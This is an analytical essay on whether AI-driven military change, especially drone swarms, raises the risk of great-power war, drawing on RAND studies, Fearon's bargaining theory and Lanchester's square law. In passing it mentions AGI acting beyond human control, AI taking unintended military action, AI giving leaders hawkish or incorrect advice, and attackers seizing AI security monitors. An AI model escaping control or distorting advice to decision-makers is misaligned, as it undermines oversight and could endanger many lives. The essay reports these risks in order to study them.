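# Do AI-enabled military revolutions make great-power war more likely?

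## The claim, the counter-claim and the terms of the debate

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out targets, steer drones and search for weak points in computer networks. Strategists disagree about how this affects the risk of war between the most powerful states. For example, they disagree about whether war between the United States and China would become more likely if one of them fielded large swarms of AI-directed drones several years before the other had anything comparable.

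Some strategists think AI-enabled military revolutions make great-power war more likely. A state with drone swarms might attack because it expects to win, and a rival without them might attack early because it expects to lose if it waits. Others answer that the swarms would give a state less of an advantage than they seem to, above all against a country with nuclear weapons, so neither state would have much new reason to fight.

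Part of the technology is already in use. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) recounts an attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026, by Russian drones that were guided by AI and beyond their operators' control. Their software had been trained to look for fuel canisters. One drone miscalculated its flight path and killed three people who were running for shelter. The drones found their own way to a target, but Moffett describes no coordination among them, which they would need to be a swarm.

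### The terms

A great power is a state able to fight any other state in a major war. Today the great powers are chiefly the United States, China and Russia, all of which have nuclear weapons. In a great-power war, such states fight each other directly. A war between the United States and China over Taiwan would be a great-power war, but Russia's war in Ukraine is not, because Russia is the only great power that has sent its army.

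A military revolution is a change in technology, organisation and doctrine that makes older ways of fighting markedly less effective. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, gives the aircraft carrier as an example. The American and Japanese navies both had advanced carriers and aircraft, but in CSET's account the Americans worked out the new ways of operating that ended the battleship's dominance. Andrew Marshall, who long directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, wrote that "the revolution itself takes place only when new concepts of operation develop". Buying many drones is therefore not enough for a revolution, though an army might achieve one by rebuilding itself around them.

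A drone swarm is a group of many uncrewed vehicles that coordinate with one another without each needing a pilot. If a defender shoots down one drone in a swarm of several hundred, another can take over its target. The defence analyst Paul Scharre told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that a shift towards swarming warfare was probable over the next several decades, with large numbers of autonomous drones in the air, on land, at sea and underwater.

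First-mover advantage is what a state gains by having a new military capability before its rivals. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon mentions Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. First-mover advantage is easily confused with first-strike advantage, which is how much better a state does in a war if it attacks first than if its enemy does. For example, if two rivals park their aircraft in the open within range of each other's missiles, there is a first-strike advantage because whoever fires first destroys the other's planes on the ground. This is true even if both sides have had the missiles for decades.

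Second-strike capability means nuclear forces that can survive an attack and still retaliate. Missile submarines hidden at sea are the standard example.

The last pair of terms concerns the reason for an attack. A state attacks preemptively because it believes the enemy is about to attack, and preventively because it expects the rival to be stronger later. The usual example of preemption is Israel's air strikes on Egypt in June 1967, when Israeli leaders feared an imminent Arab attack. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, because Iraq had no nuclear weapon. Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND notes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a preemptive war may be lawful, but a preventive one usually is not. In the drone case, a rival that bombs the factories before the first swarm is ready attacks preventively. If it strikes because it thinks the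 swarms are about to take off, it attacks preemptively.

### The worried view

Much of the debate is about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and treats drone swarms as one of the things AGI might make possible. Definitions of AGI vary. Jim Mitre of RAND defines it as human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Mueller adds the ability to improve itself and to create new applications without human help. Fearon uses the term so broadly that it includes everything from today's machine learning to superintelligence, so his argument, if sound, applies to drone swarms even if AGI in the narrower sense never arrives.

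In February 2025 Mitre and his colleague Joel Predd listed five national security problems that AGI might pose. Mitre (2025) presented the list to a US Senate subcommittee the following month in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. The first problem is "wonder weapons": AGI might suddenly produce a decisive weapon that gives a large first-mover advantage. In Mitre's example, a system becomes so good at finding and exploiting holes in an enemy's cyber defences that its first attack leaves the enemy unable to respond with a cyberattack of its own. The battlefield equivalent would be a drone swarm that no air defence could stop. To make the cyber example seem less fanciful, Mitre asked the senators to imagine a laboratory announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human ones.

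The next problem on the list is a slower shift in the balance of power. AI might change whether hiding beats finding, whether a few precise weapons beat a mass of cheap ones, or whether central command beats dispersed command. States that adapted well could gain greatly in influence. Mitre drew on the history of military innovation, in which adopting a technology well has mattered more than making the breakthrough first. That history is slightly at odds with the fear of wonder weapons. It implies that a lead of a few years in the laboratory matters much less, and that the state to worry about may not be the one that made the breakthrough first.

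The other three problems are that AGI could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, that it could act as an independent agent beyond human control, and that the race to build it could itself cause instability. The last bears directly on great-power war. Mitre warned that states' beliefs about AGI could become as important as the technology, and that misjudgements might lead to preemptive action. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, argues that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thinks a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Sarah Kreps, in the same volume, thinks the danger is greatest in the period before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got. She would like that period to be short, whereas Brundage considers the speed of the race a danger in itself.

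Mitre's testimony lists possible problems but does not fully explain how a new weapon would lead a state to attack. An article in The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, adds the missing step. It says a new technology may shift the balance of power so far that states believe either that they hold an advantage or that they are so vulnerable that they must attack. The article adds that technologies rarely create immediate and lasting advantages in taking and holding territory. On this account, the danger comes mainly from what states believe about the balance of power, even if they are wrong.

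### The argument that moving first pays little

The opposing case runs through four premises to two conclusions.

1. Gains on the battlefield are limited. Even excellent AI does not make a well-prepared defence easy to break.
2. Rivals catch up. They copy the new weapon or find ways to blunt it, and the lead shrinks.
3. Nuclear retaliation survives. AI is unlikely to let an attacker destroy, disable or intercept all of a great power's nuclear weapons.
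4. Attacking is a gamble. No leader can know beforehand how untried weapons will perform against a capable enemy, and a mistake could be ruinous.
5. Therefore, between great powers, having the new weapons first pays little.
6. Therefore a military revolution does not by itself make great-power war much likelier.

The political scientist Alex Weisiger comes closest to accepting the whole argument. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he accepts that AGI would bring military benefits, including drone swarms, but expects countermeasures, nuclear weapons and the risks of attacking to keep first-mover advantages fairly small. He therefore considers preemptive and preventive wars over AGI unlikely. His support for the second premise relies more on rivals countering a weapon than on their copying it, and the two can happen at very different speeds.

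Fearon, the main defender of the third premise, argues that AGI will not much increase a state's ability to take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed one. Of the five problems on Mitre and Predd's list, he judges wonder weapons and a shift in the balance of power too unlikely to warrant intensive arms racing or preemptive attacks. He gives more weight to the spread of weapons of mass destruction to individuals and small groups.

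The argument does not need all its premises to hold at once. If nuclear retaliation is secure, a state gains little by trying to conquer a nuclear-armed rival, even if its swarms can defeat every conventional army. But a threat of nuclear retaliation is less credible over an island or a strip of border, and Fearon accepts that the first states to exploit AI on the battlefield may be able to seize marginal territory. In a war over such territory, the argument depends on the other three premises. These are claims about tactics, production and timing, so evidence from the next few years of fighting could more easily overturn them.

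The step from line 5 to line 6 is also weaker than it looks. Small real advantages keep the peace only if leaders know that they are small, so a sceptic who is right about the weapons could still be wrong about the risk of war. Weisiger grants that military AI will be destabilising if leaders come to believe the stronger claims for it. Mueller likewise holds that, for deterrence, what decision-makers believe about progress towards AGI matters more than the actual rate of progress.

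### Six pathways to war

Lines 1 to 5 concern the advantage that new weapons bring, and AI might contribute to a war in other ways. Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak set out a wider range in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published on July 15, 2025. Mitre thus helped to write both the list of dangers and a leading statement of the case for calm. There is no contradiction in that, since a government can have good reason to plan for something that will probably not start a war. RAND summarises the six pathways as follows:

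- Shifts in the balance of power: AI gives a state large military or economic advantages, and its leaders see new opportunities for aggression.
- Preventive war: leaders who fear that a rival will gain such advantages consider attacking to stop it.
- Cheaper aggression: AI cuts the human and material costs of war, so the barriers to starting one appear lower.
- Upheaval at home: AI disrupts the economy and society, and leaders look to turn public frustration outwards.
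- Accidents: AI takes military action that nobody intended, through a malfunction or a loss of control, and so starts or escalates a crisis.
- Distorted decisions: AI tools give leaders incorrect or very hawkish advice, which raises the risk of miscalculation.

Burdette and his co-authors conclude that none of these is likely to directly trigger a major war. They point to restraints that have worked before. Leaders tend to manage crises and avoid escalating them, nuclear deterrence discourages aggression, and institutions, human oversight and crisis-management arrangements limit the risk further.

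The claim that moving first brings little advantage answers the first two pathways, because the leading state then has little to exploit and its rival has little to fear. It only partly answers the third, because using drones instead of soldiers reduces the attacker's casualties but not the damage from nuclear retaliation. It does almost nothing to rebut the arguments about upheaval, accidents and distorted decisions, where the sceptics must rely on cautious leaders and working safeguards. Those safeguards were tested, in a sense, in spring 2026, when the US military reportedly prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East after an AI chatbot misidentified materials on board. *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026) quotes a CNN source as saying that the episode "almost started a war".

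### What "by itself" means

Line 6 compares two worlds that have the same quarrels, leaders and alliances, but AI transforms warfare in only one of them. The sceptics claim that great-power war is about as likely in both. Mueller frames the question in much the same way when he asks whether the AI race will bring hostilities "that would not otherwise occur".

As a hypothetical example, if the chance of a great-power war in the next decade were 20 percent with or without the military revolution, the sceptics would be right, despite the great danger. If the revolution raised the chance from 1 percent to 3 percent, they would be wrong, even though war would remain unlikely.

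The comparison also determines which wars count as evidence. Mueller points out that in a war over Taiwan, either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken or coerce its opponent. AI would then be a target in a war it had not caused. But if Beijing invaded only because it expected its drone swarms to win, and would otherwise have waited, AI would be a cause of the war, even though the dispute over Taiwan is much older than the technology.

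Burdette and his co-authors write, in a much-quoted line, that "Decisions to start wars are fundamentally about politics, not technology." This does not settle whether AI makes war more likely, because leaders with a political aim still have to ask whether force would achieve it and what losses it would bring, and weapons affect the answer. The World Peace Foundation's *Is Superintelligent AI Already Waging World War X?* grants that the line may be true but argues that any risk above zero is cause for alarm. That is a fair point about how much risk to tolerate, but it does not establish whether AI adds to the risk.

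Holding disputes fixed leaves out the ways AI may change them. If mass unemployment caused by AI made a government more belligerent, the resulting war would have a political cause that AI had helped to create. A comparison that keeps politics constant would leave out that cause, so the framing suits questions about weapons better than those about domestic upheaval.

No one on the sceptical side promises peace either. Fearon holds that major armed conflict remains possible even between states whose nuclear forces could survive any attack. He argues that in an intense crisis such states compete in their willingness to risk nuclear escalation, and that nuclear war becomes more likely the more they care about what is at stake, as they did over Berlin and Cuba and might over Taiwan.

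## Why a shift in military power need not lead to war

The sceptics' four premises imply that new weapons bring a great power little advantage. Bargaining theory gives a separate reason to doubt that a military revolution causes war, even if the advantage is large. If drone swarms plainly make one state much stronger, its rival can concede more in negotiations instead of fighting and losing. The revolution then changes what each state gets, and a war would need some further cause.

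Fearon set out the standard version of this argument in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), three decades before he wrote about AI. Because war destroys lives and wealth, both sides would do better to agree beforehand on whatever the war would decide. To explain a war, one therefore has to show what kept the two sides from such a deal, and not just that one side expected to gain from fighting.

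Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, describe how this idea changed the study of war. Scholars used to treat the aggressor's motive, such as territory or prestige, as a sufficient explanation. Under the newer theory, a conflict of interest is necessary for war but not sufficient, so scholars must also explain what prevented a settlement. Lake and Wan write that power affects who gains more from a settlement "but not the probability of war". If that were always true, it would be strong reason to think that military revolutions don't cause wars.

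### The bargaining range

Suppose that two states, A and B, dispute a territory worth 1 to each of them, and that they can divide it in any proportion. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and otherwise B does. The harm from fighting is as bad for A as losing an amount a of the territory, and as bad for B as losing an amount b. If a is 0.1, for example, fighting is as harmful to A as losing a tenth of the territory. Both numbers depend on how much each state cares about the territory as well as on the damage from war. If A cares little about the territory, a is high even if few of A's soldiers would die.

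On average, A gets p − a from a war, so it prefers any larger share to fighting. B gets 1 − p − b, so it would rather let A have any share below p + b than fight. Both therefore prefer a settlement to war if it gives A a share between p − a and p + b. This interval is called the bargaining range, and it exists whenever war is costly.

Fearon gives the example of two people dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. A fight is worth $30 to each of them on average, so both do better than fighting under any split that gives each more than $30.

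Suppose a and b are both 0.1. If A and B are evenly matched, p is 0.5 and the bargaining range runs from 0.4 to 0.6. If A then builds drone swarms that raise p to 0.8, the range runs from 0.7 to 0.9. A would no longer accept an equal split, because it could expect 0.7 from a war. But the range is as wide as before, and a split that gave A 0.8 would still leave both states better off than fighting.

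Slantchev (2014) points out in *National Security Strategy* that even a state that is certain to lose has something to bargain with, because its enemy would still bear the costs of war. If A were certain to win (p = 1) but fighting would cost it the equivalent of a tenth of the territory (a = 0.1), A would do better to leave B anything up to a tenth than to fight.

Peace in this sense can be very unpleasant. When p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the threat of attack may force B to hand over nearly a third of the territory. If Taiwan surrendered to China without fighting because its position had become hopeless, that would count as successful bargaining under the theory.

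### What A does not know about B

In the model so far, both states know everything that matters, so they never fight. Fearon also considers what happens when only B knows how costly it would find a war. In his simplest version, A makes a single demand, and B either accepts it or fights. Suppose A considers B's cost equally likely to be any number between 0 and C.

If A demands a share x, B gets 1 − x by accepting and 1 − p − b by fighting, so B fights if b is less than x − p. Let d = x − p, the amount by which A's demand exceeds its chance of winning. The chance that B fights is then d/C.

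A has to weigh a better deal against a greater risk of war. If it raises its demand by a tiny amount, it gains that amount whenever B accepts, which happens with probability 1 − d/C. But the chance of war also goes up, by the same tiny amount divided by C. Each time a war replaces a deal, A loses d + a, because it gets p − a on average instead of p + d. A's best demand is the one at which the gain and the loss are equal:

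1 − d/C = (d + a)/C

Solving this gives d = (C − a)/2. A's best demand is therefore p + (C − a)/2, and the chance of war is

(C − a)/(2C)

This holds as long as a is below C and the demand does not exceed the whole territory. If a is at least C, A does best to demand exactly p, which B accepts.

In these formulas, A's chance of winning affects how much A demands but not the chance of war. When A becomes stronger, it demands more, but B's prospects in a war get worse by the same amount, so B is no more likely to refuse. The table starts with an even contest and then changes one number at a time.

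| Case | p | a | C | A's best demand | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 25% |
| A becomes better at winning | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 25% |
| Robots halve A's cost of fighting | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.575 | 37.5% |
| A is less sure of B's cost | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.65 | 37.5% |
| Retaliation doubles A's cost | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0% |

At the starting point, A could demand 0.5 and be sure of peace. It demands 0.55 instead, which raises its average return to only 0.5125 and creates a one-in-four chance of war.

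In the second case, a military revolution makes A better at winning and changes nothing else. The chance of war stays at 25 percent, as the sceptics would predict.

In the third case, A has replaced soldiers with machines. It is no more likely to win, but it loses less by fighting, so it bargains harder and B refuses more often. Burdette et al. describe this as the "cheaper aggression" pathway. How much it matters depends on whether drones really make force cheaper to use and on who has them. If B's possible losses from fighting halve as well, so that C is 0.1, the chance of war returns to 25 percent, because it depends only on the ratio of a to C. In this model, cheap robots therefore raise the risk of war most while only one side has them.

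The fourth case represents a new kind of warfare whose effects on the rival are hard to foresee. A's planners might not know, for example, how badly a long campaign of cyberattacks and drone strikes would hurt B's economy. Raising C from 0.2 to 0.4 makes war more likely because A's greater uncertainty outweighs the doubling of B's average cost, which might otherwise make war less likely. The effect of uncertainty is clearer if B's average cost stays at 0.1 and A learns that the actual cost is between 0.05 and 0.15. A's best demand is still 0.55, but B is now certain to accept it, so the chance of war falls from 25 percent to zero.

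In the last case, B can retaliate so heavily that A's cost of war equals the highest cost B might bear. A would then lose too much if B refused its demand, so it does not risk asking for more than p. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon makes the corresponding real-world argument that even excellent drone swarms would not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed state.

The zero in the table does not prove that nuclear weapons prevent war. A's own weapons would raise B's costs too, and if a is 0.2 and C is 0.4, the chance of war is again 25 percent. In a nuclear war, both sides' costs could be many times greater than anything in dispute. If a is 10 and B's cost is anywhere from 0 to 20, A's best move is to demand the whole territory, because B will almost certainly give way. B fights only if its cost is below 0.5, which has a probability of 2.5 percent, but the war would be far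 worse. It is odd that A should get everything when both states face ruin, and this happens because the rules let only A make a demand.

### When borders no longer match power

In *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, Powell (1996) changed those rules and found that power can affect the chance of war after all. In his model, the territory is already divided at the start, and A holds a share q. The states take turns making offers, and the old division stays in place until they agree on a new one or one of them attacks. Each state knows p but not the other's cost of fighting, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

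In this model, the chance of war depends on the gap between what A could expect to win (p) and what it already has (q). If the two are equal, neither state can gain by force and the chance of war is zero. For gaps up to 0.5, the chance of war is the gap minus its square, so it rises to 25 percent and stays there for larger gaps.

Suppose A and B are evenly matched and each hold half the territory, and new weapons then raise A's chance of winning to 0.8. The gap between A's chance of winning and its share of the territory is now 0.3. A would rather fight than keep its half if its cost of fighting is below 0.3, but B does not know A's cost. If B's own cost is below 0.4, B concedes nothing and runs a 30 percent risk of war. If B's cost is higher, it offers A some territory to reduce the risk. Averaged over all the costs B might have, the risk of war is 21 percent, up from zero before the new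 weapons.

Powell traces the disagreement to the situations he and Fearon had in mind. In Fearon's model, state A presents state B with a fait accompli, such as seizing an island and daring B to take it back. In Powell's model, the states argue over a division that stands until one of them uses force. Great powers deal with each other in both ways, but most of the time they live with inherited borders and alliances, so Powell's model is probably the better guide to how a long rivalry becomes dangerous. Lake and Wan's statement that power does not affect the probability of war is too strong, because it holds in only some bargaining models.

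Powell's result also implies that a shift in power can make war less likely, by closing the gap between what a state holds and what it could expect to win by fighting. If A has a 0.7 chance of winning but holds only half the territory, the chance of war is 16 percent. New weapons that helped B and lowered A's chance of winning to 0.5 would reduce the chance of war to zero. A revolution makes war more likely when it favours a state that already has less than it could expect to win. If AI made an invasion of Taiwan much more likely to succeed, for example, the present arrangement there would fall even further short of what Beijing might take by force.

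### What stops states from agreeing

The theory gives three main reasons a war might start. States may have private information about their strength or resolve, they may gain a large advantage by striking first, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal.

When B has private information about its willingness to fight, A can't rely on B to report it truthfully. Whatever the truth, B has a reason to exaggerate, because A would demand less from a more willing opponent. Fearon shows that in his model, B's announcements don't affect A's demand or the chance of war if B loses nothing by making them. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's leaders gave the warning little weight. Three days earlier, their secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

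States can make their warnings more credible by doing something costly, such as mobilising troops, but such steps can themselves bring war closer.

Secrets about military strength cause similar trouble. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own recently reformed army. Fearon argues that it could not have shared this knowledge to get a better deal, because the Russians would not have believed mere claims and revealing how Japan planned to fight would have made it less likely to win. A state with a new way of using drone swarms might face the same difficulty, because a convincing demonstration could show the enemy how to counter them.

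A disagreement of this kind can eliminate the bargaining range. Suppose both costs are again 0.1, and A thinks it has a 0.8 chance of winning while B thinks A's chance is only 0.5. A will insist on at least 0.7 and B will concede at most 0.6. No deal is possible if A's estimate of p exceeds B's by more than the combined cost of the war, which here is 0.2. Revolutionary weapons that nobody has tried against a capable enemy could easily produce a gap that large, even if they had little effect on the real odds.

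A first-strike advantage causes a different problem. If attacking first greatly improves a state's chances, each side will hold off only if a settlement gives it a larger share, and the two shares may add up to more than there is to divide. Fearon doubts that this often rules out peace altogether. He thinks it more often narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept, which makes the other obstacles to a deal harder to overcome.

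His remaining explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal better than war exists but one side cannot be trusted to keep it. (Fearon counts first-strike advantage as a special case, since neither state can credibly promise not to attack by surprise.) A state growing stronger cannot bind itself not to demand more later, so its rival may prefer to fight now. Disputed territory can create the same problem. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it feared he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that both had wanted to avoid.

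Writers on AI disagree about how often such obstacles will arise. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses Fearon's theory to argue that private information and, above all, commitment problems create a significant risk of war before one state develops artificial superintelligence. Fearon's work on signalling examines how a state can prove that it is willing to fight. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) instead examines how a state that may soon gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI could prove that it would not use that advantage to violate its rival's sovereignty. The rival has to decide whether to attack first without knowing whether this is true. The paper compares several ways for the stronger state to make its promise believable, including tying its own hands and committing resources that it cannot recover. A stronger state can thus reduce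 the danger if it finds a form of restraint that its rival can observe.

### How far real states fit the model

In the model, each state is a single rational actor, and Lake and Wan regard doubts about leaders' rationality as the main challenge to the theory. Fearon describes an ideal case to show what mistakes and domestic politics add to it, without claiming that leaders are always rational. He suggests that simple misjudgement may matter more than military secrets. If secrets were often decisive, leaders would sometimes conclude from a rival's firmness that the rival was stronger than they had thought, and he knew of no clear example of this in any crisis. This is a good defence of the model as a tool, but it does not guarantee that governments will find the deals that exist in the model.

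The model is also hard to check against events. Gartzke (1999) argued in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a particular war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. A crisis that ends peacefully fits a 25 percent chance of war about as well as a 37.5 percent chance. The numbers in the table can show which changes raise the risk, but they do not estimate the risk of any actual war.

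Another assumption is that leaders do not like gambling with their countries. A leader who would rather take an even chance of winning or losing everything than accept a certain half might fight despite the costs. Fearon thinks few leaders, except possibly Hitler, have had this preference, because most want to keep the power and territory they have.

The assumption that states can divide the stake is more doubtful. In 1870 France and Prussia went to war after a dispute over who would take the Spanish throne, which could not be divided between two candidates. Fearon replies that states can usually add money or concessions on other issues to make a compromise possible. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. But Fearon concedes that nationalism has made such trades much harder. Beijing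 and Taipei could in principle agree on any of many degrees of autonomy, but if either government saw sovereignty as all or nothing, it would reject most of them.

When a stake really is indivisible, the balance of power can determine whether states fight. Suppose one side must take everything and both costs are 0.1. The states fight when p is 0.5 or 0.8, because neither possible outcome lies in the bargaining range. If p rises above 0.9, A's advantage is so large that B would rather give up the whole territory than fight for it, and war is avoided.

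Finally, the people who choose war may not be the ones who suffer from it. Fearon calls such cases very important in practice but leaves them out of his analysis. Slantchev notes that rulers who would gain more from a war than their society, and lose less, may be biased towards fighting. A ruler who expects to lose office may also gamble on war. The model can allow for this if a stands for the leader's own cost instead of the country's. With the starting numbers, a leader who would bear no cost runs a 50 percent risk of war, compared with 25 percent for one who would bear the full cost. If the leader expects to benefit from the war by more than it would cost B, there may be no deal that both sides prefer to war. Weapons that spare a government the political damage from military deaths could therefore raise the risk of war even if war remained ruinous for the country.

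The model also leaves out the cost of keeping the peace. Slantchev observes that states may have to spend heavily to maintain the balance of power on which a settlement rests, and may then expect to lose less by fighting than by staying armed for decades. Suppose that each side would spend 0.12 on an AI arms race, or lose 0.1 in a war that ended the race. The two states would have 0.76 left to share in peace, but an average of 0.8 between them after a war. No division of 0.76 can give both states at least what they expect from war. They could agree to spend less, but each would then have to trust the other not to keep building weapons in secret.

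## What autonomous drones and swarms gain in battle

In the bargaining models, a new weapon affects the risk of war mainly by changing a state's chance of winning or its cost of fighting. How much AI would change either depends on its effects in battle. Much of the case for drone swarms rests on their numbers, and a mathematical model from the First World War explains why numbers matter so much.

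### Lanchester's square law

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how two forces wear each other down when every unit can fire at any enemy unit. Suppose 300 cheap drones meet 100 advanced fighter jets, and a jet destroys drones nine times as fast as a drone destroys jets. If each drone destroys a jet every 100 minutes on average, the drones at first destroy three jets a minute, while the jets destroy nine drones a minute. Both sides therefore lose 3 percent of their force in the first minute. That leaves 291 drones and 97 jets, still three to one, and the two forces keep shrinking together until almost nothing is left of either.

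In general, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units, so 300 drones are an even match for 100 jets that are each nine times as effective (1 × 300² = 9 × 100² = 90,000). Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and gives the enemy more targets to get through.

The square can be derived from each side's losses. If M drones each have effectiveness m and N jets each have effectiveness n, then in a very short time t the drones lose nNt of their number and the jets lose mMt. As a result, mM² falls by 2mM × nNt and nN² falls by 2nN × mMt, which are equal. The difference between mM² and nN² therefore stays constant throughout the battle, and the side that starts with the larger figure wins. With 400 drones instead of 300, the drones would win and have about 265 left.

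The law also implies that a swarm is much stronger if all its drones can gather at the same place and time than if they arrive in groups. If the 300 drones arrive in three separate waves of 100, the jets destroy every wave and still have about 82 aircraft left.

All this assumes that every unit can see and reach the enemy, that fire shifts at once from destroyed targets to surviving ones, and that nobody retreats or sends reinforcements. If the two sides instead fire blindly into an area, strength rises only in proportion to numbers. It would then take 900 drones to match the 100 jets.

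Lanchester also assumed a continuous stream of fire, with each bullet or shell doing a little damage. Davis (2025) points out in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that attack drones are more like missiles. They arrive in salvos and do heavy damage when they hit, but a defender can intercept them. The US Navy captain Wayne Hughes devised separate equations for such weapons, in which the damage depends on how many get past the defences. If a ship can stop 20 drones at once, a salvo of 20 scores no hits, one of 25 scores five and one of 40 scores 20.

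Hughes found that navies should spread their strength across a larger number of less capable ships, although he had set out to show the opposite. If one salvo can destroy several ships, a weaker but well-dispersed fleet can beat a stronger one by landing the first effective blow. Hughes's equations often favour dispersing forces, unlike Lanchester's, which favour concentrating them.

Davis thinks soldiers on a battlefield full of cheap drones need both to mass and to disperse, but in different places. They need to mass to take a position or hold it against an assault. But a large group attracts drones and artillery as it approaches, so soldiers have to disperse on the way, come together quickly for the attack and then disperse again. Tanks are also vulnerable as they approach. Davis estimates that a single drone operator can launch six attacks on an advancing American M1A2 tank before the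 tank's gun comes within range.

### RAND's four competitions

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, RAND, January 2026) divides warfare into four contests and considers how AI might change each: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against dispersed command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. Heitzenrater and colleagues call it a conceptual framework and a preliminary assessment. Its conclusions are informed predictions based on models, computing theory and historical examples.

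They expect AI to favour large numbers of cheaper machines. Their example is the Me 262, a German jet of the Second World War that was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang. By Lanchester's law, three Mustangs for every jet would have been enough to match it. They suggest that nine to one is probably about the largest advantage in quality that a state can expect over a sophisticated rival, though a single comparison of two aircraft from 1945 is weak evidence for such a limit.

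The study estimates that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would, according to ScienceBlog's summary, *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*. Three hundred of the robots would cost about as much as 64 J-20s, yet could match 100 J-20s even if each J-20 were nine times as effective as a robot. At that price, the robots are the better buy unless a crewed jet is at least about 22 times as effective as one of them (22 is roughly the square of 4.7).

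In ScienceBlog's illustration, 950 drones beat 300 superior jets "every time". Under the square law, 900 drones would evenly match those jets, so the drones' margin is narrow, and a real battle would be less predictable.

Robotic aircraft are cheaper than crewed ones partly because they need no cockpit, ejection seat or life support. Air forces also don't have to train pilots to fly them, and can keep them in storage for years, like missiles. Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the US Air Force, put the price of one of its planned uncrewed combat aircraft at $25–30 million. CSIS's *CCA Signals a New Era in AI-Driven Air Combat* describes that as roughly a tenth of the original estimate for a new crewed fighter. But purchase prices leave out airfields, fuel and munitions, and a cheap drone is of little use if it can't fly far enough to reach the battle.

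The study's conclusion about hiding is less favourable to swarms. Heitzenrater and his co-authors expect the fog of war to persist and perhaps thicken, because although AI can combine images, radar returns and radio signals much faster than human analysts can, it can also manage deception. They describe a "fog of war machine" that would coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements timed for gaps in satellite coverage.

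They add that combining data from many sensors into one accurate picture is an NP-hard problem, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. This does not protect every hidden tank, because NP-hardness concerns exact answers in the hardest cases, and an attacker may need only a good guess. But a defender with enough decoys can try to make its own case a hard one.

Deception can help attackers too. In 2025, Ukraine hid small drones in tractor-trailers and used them to destroy a dozen of Russia's most valuable aircraft (Singer, 2025, *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn't Ready*).

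The study's conclusions about quantity and hiding are in tension. The square law holds only if each drone can find targets. If good hiding forces both sides to fire blindly, a force's strength grows in proportion to its numbers rather than to their square, and cheap drones lose much of their advantage over better ones.

Heitzenrater and his co-authors expect armies to keep today's mixed command system, in which senior officers set objectives and local units decide how to achieve them. AI would help both headquarters and front-line units think faster, but each would still know things the other did not.

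On cyber operations, they think AI may eventually favour the defender by helping programmers write software with fewer flaws. But the AI systems would also become targets, and an attacker who took over an AI security monitor could gain access to a whole network. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, is more worried about attackers. He argues that a shortage of experts has been the main limit on what cyberattacks achieve, and that AI will ease that shortage. Both predictions could come true at different times, since attackers can use AI against existing software before anyone replaces it.

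Like the history that Mitre drew on, the study suggests that the advantage might go to whichever side adapts its forces best. That does not imply that attackers will have the advantage, because Lanchester's equations apply equally to attacker and defender, and both can buy cheap drones.

### Why intelligence and speed may not be enough

Weisiger argues that even an AI that could plan better than any general and act faster than any soldier would struggle to win easily against a capable enemy.

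One reason is that a good opponent makes itself unpredictable. If a defender can guard only one of two roads and chooses by tossing a coin, even a perfectly intelligent attacker can't know in advance which road is open and will pick the guarded one half the time. This protection lasts only while the choice stays hidden. Once the troops move, drones or satellites may spot them, so Weisiger's argument is strongest if RAND is right about hiding.

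AI may also have blind spots. Weisiger notes that current systems solve difficult problems and then fail at basic reasoning, and he expects a military AI to have weaknesses that enemies could discover and exploit, especially when it is new. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that China's army already teaches soldiers to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that an enemy's AI misidentifies them. Such tricks may stop working as the systems improve, but a commander about to use an untested AI against a great power would not know which of them still worked.

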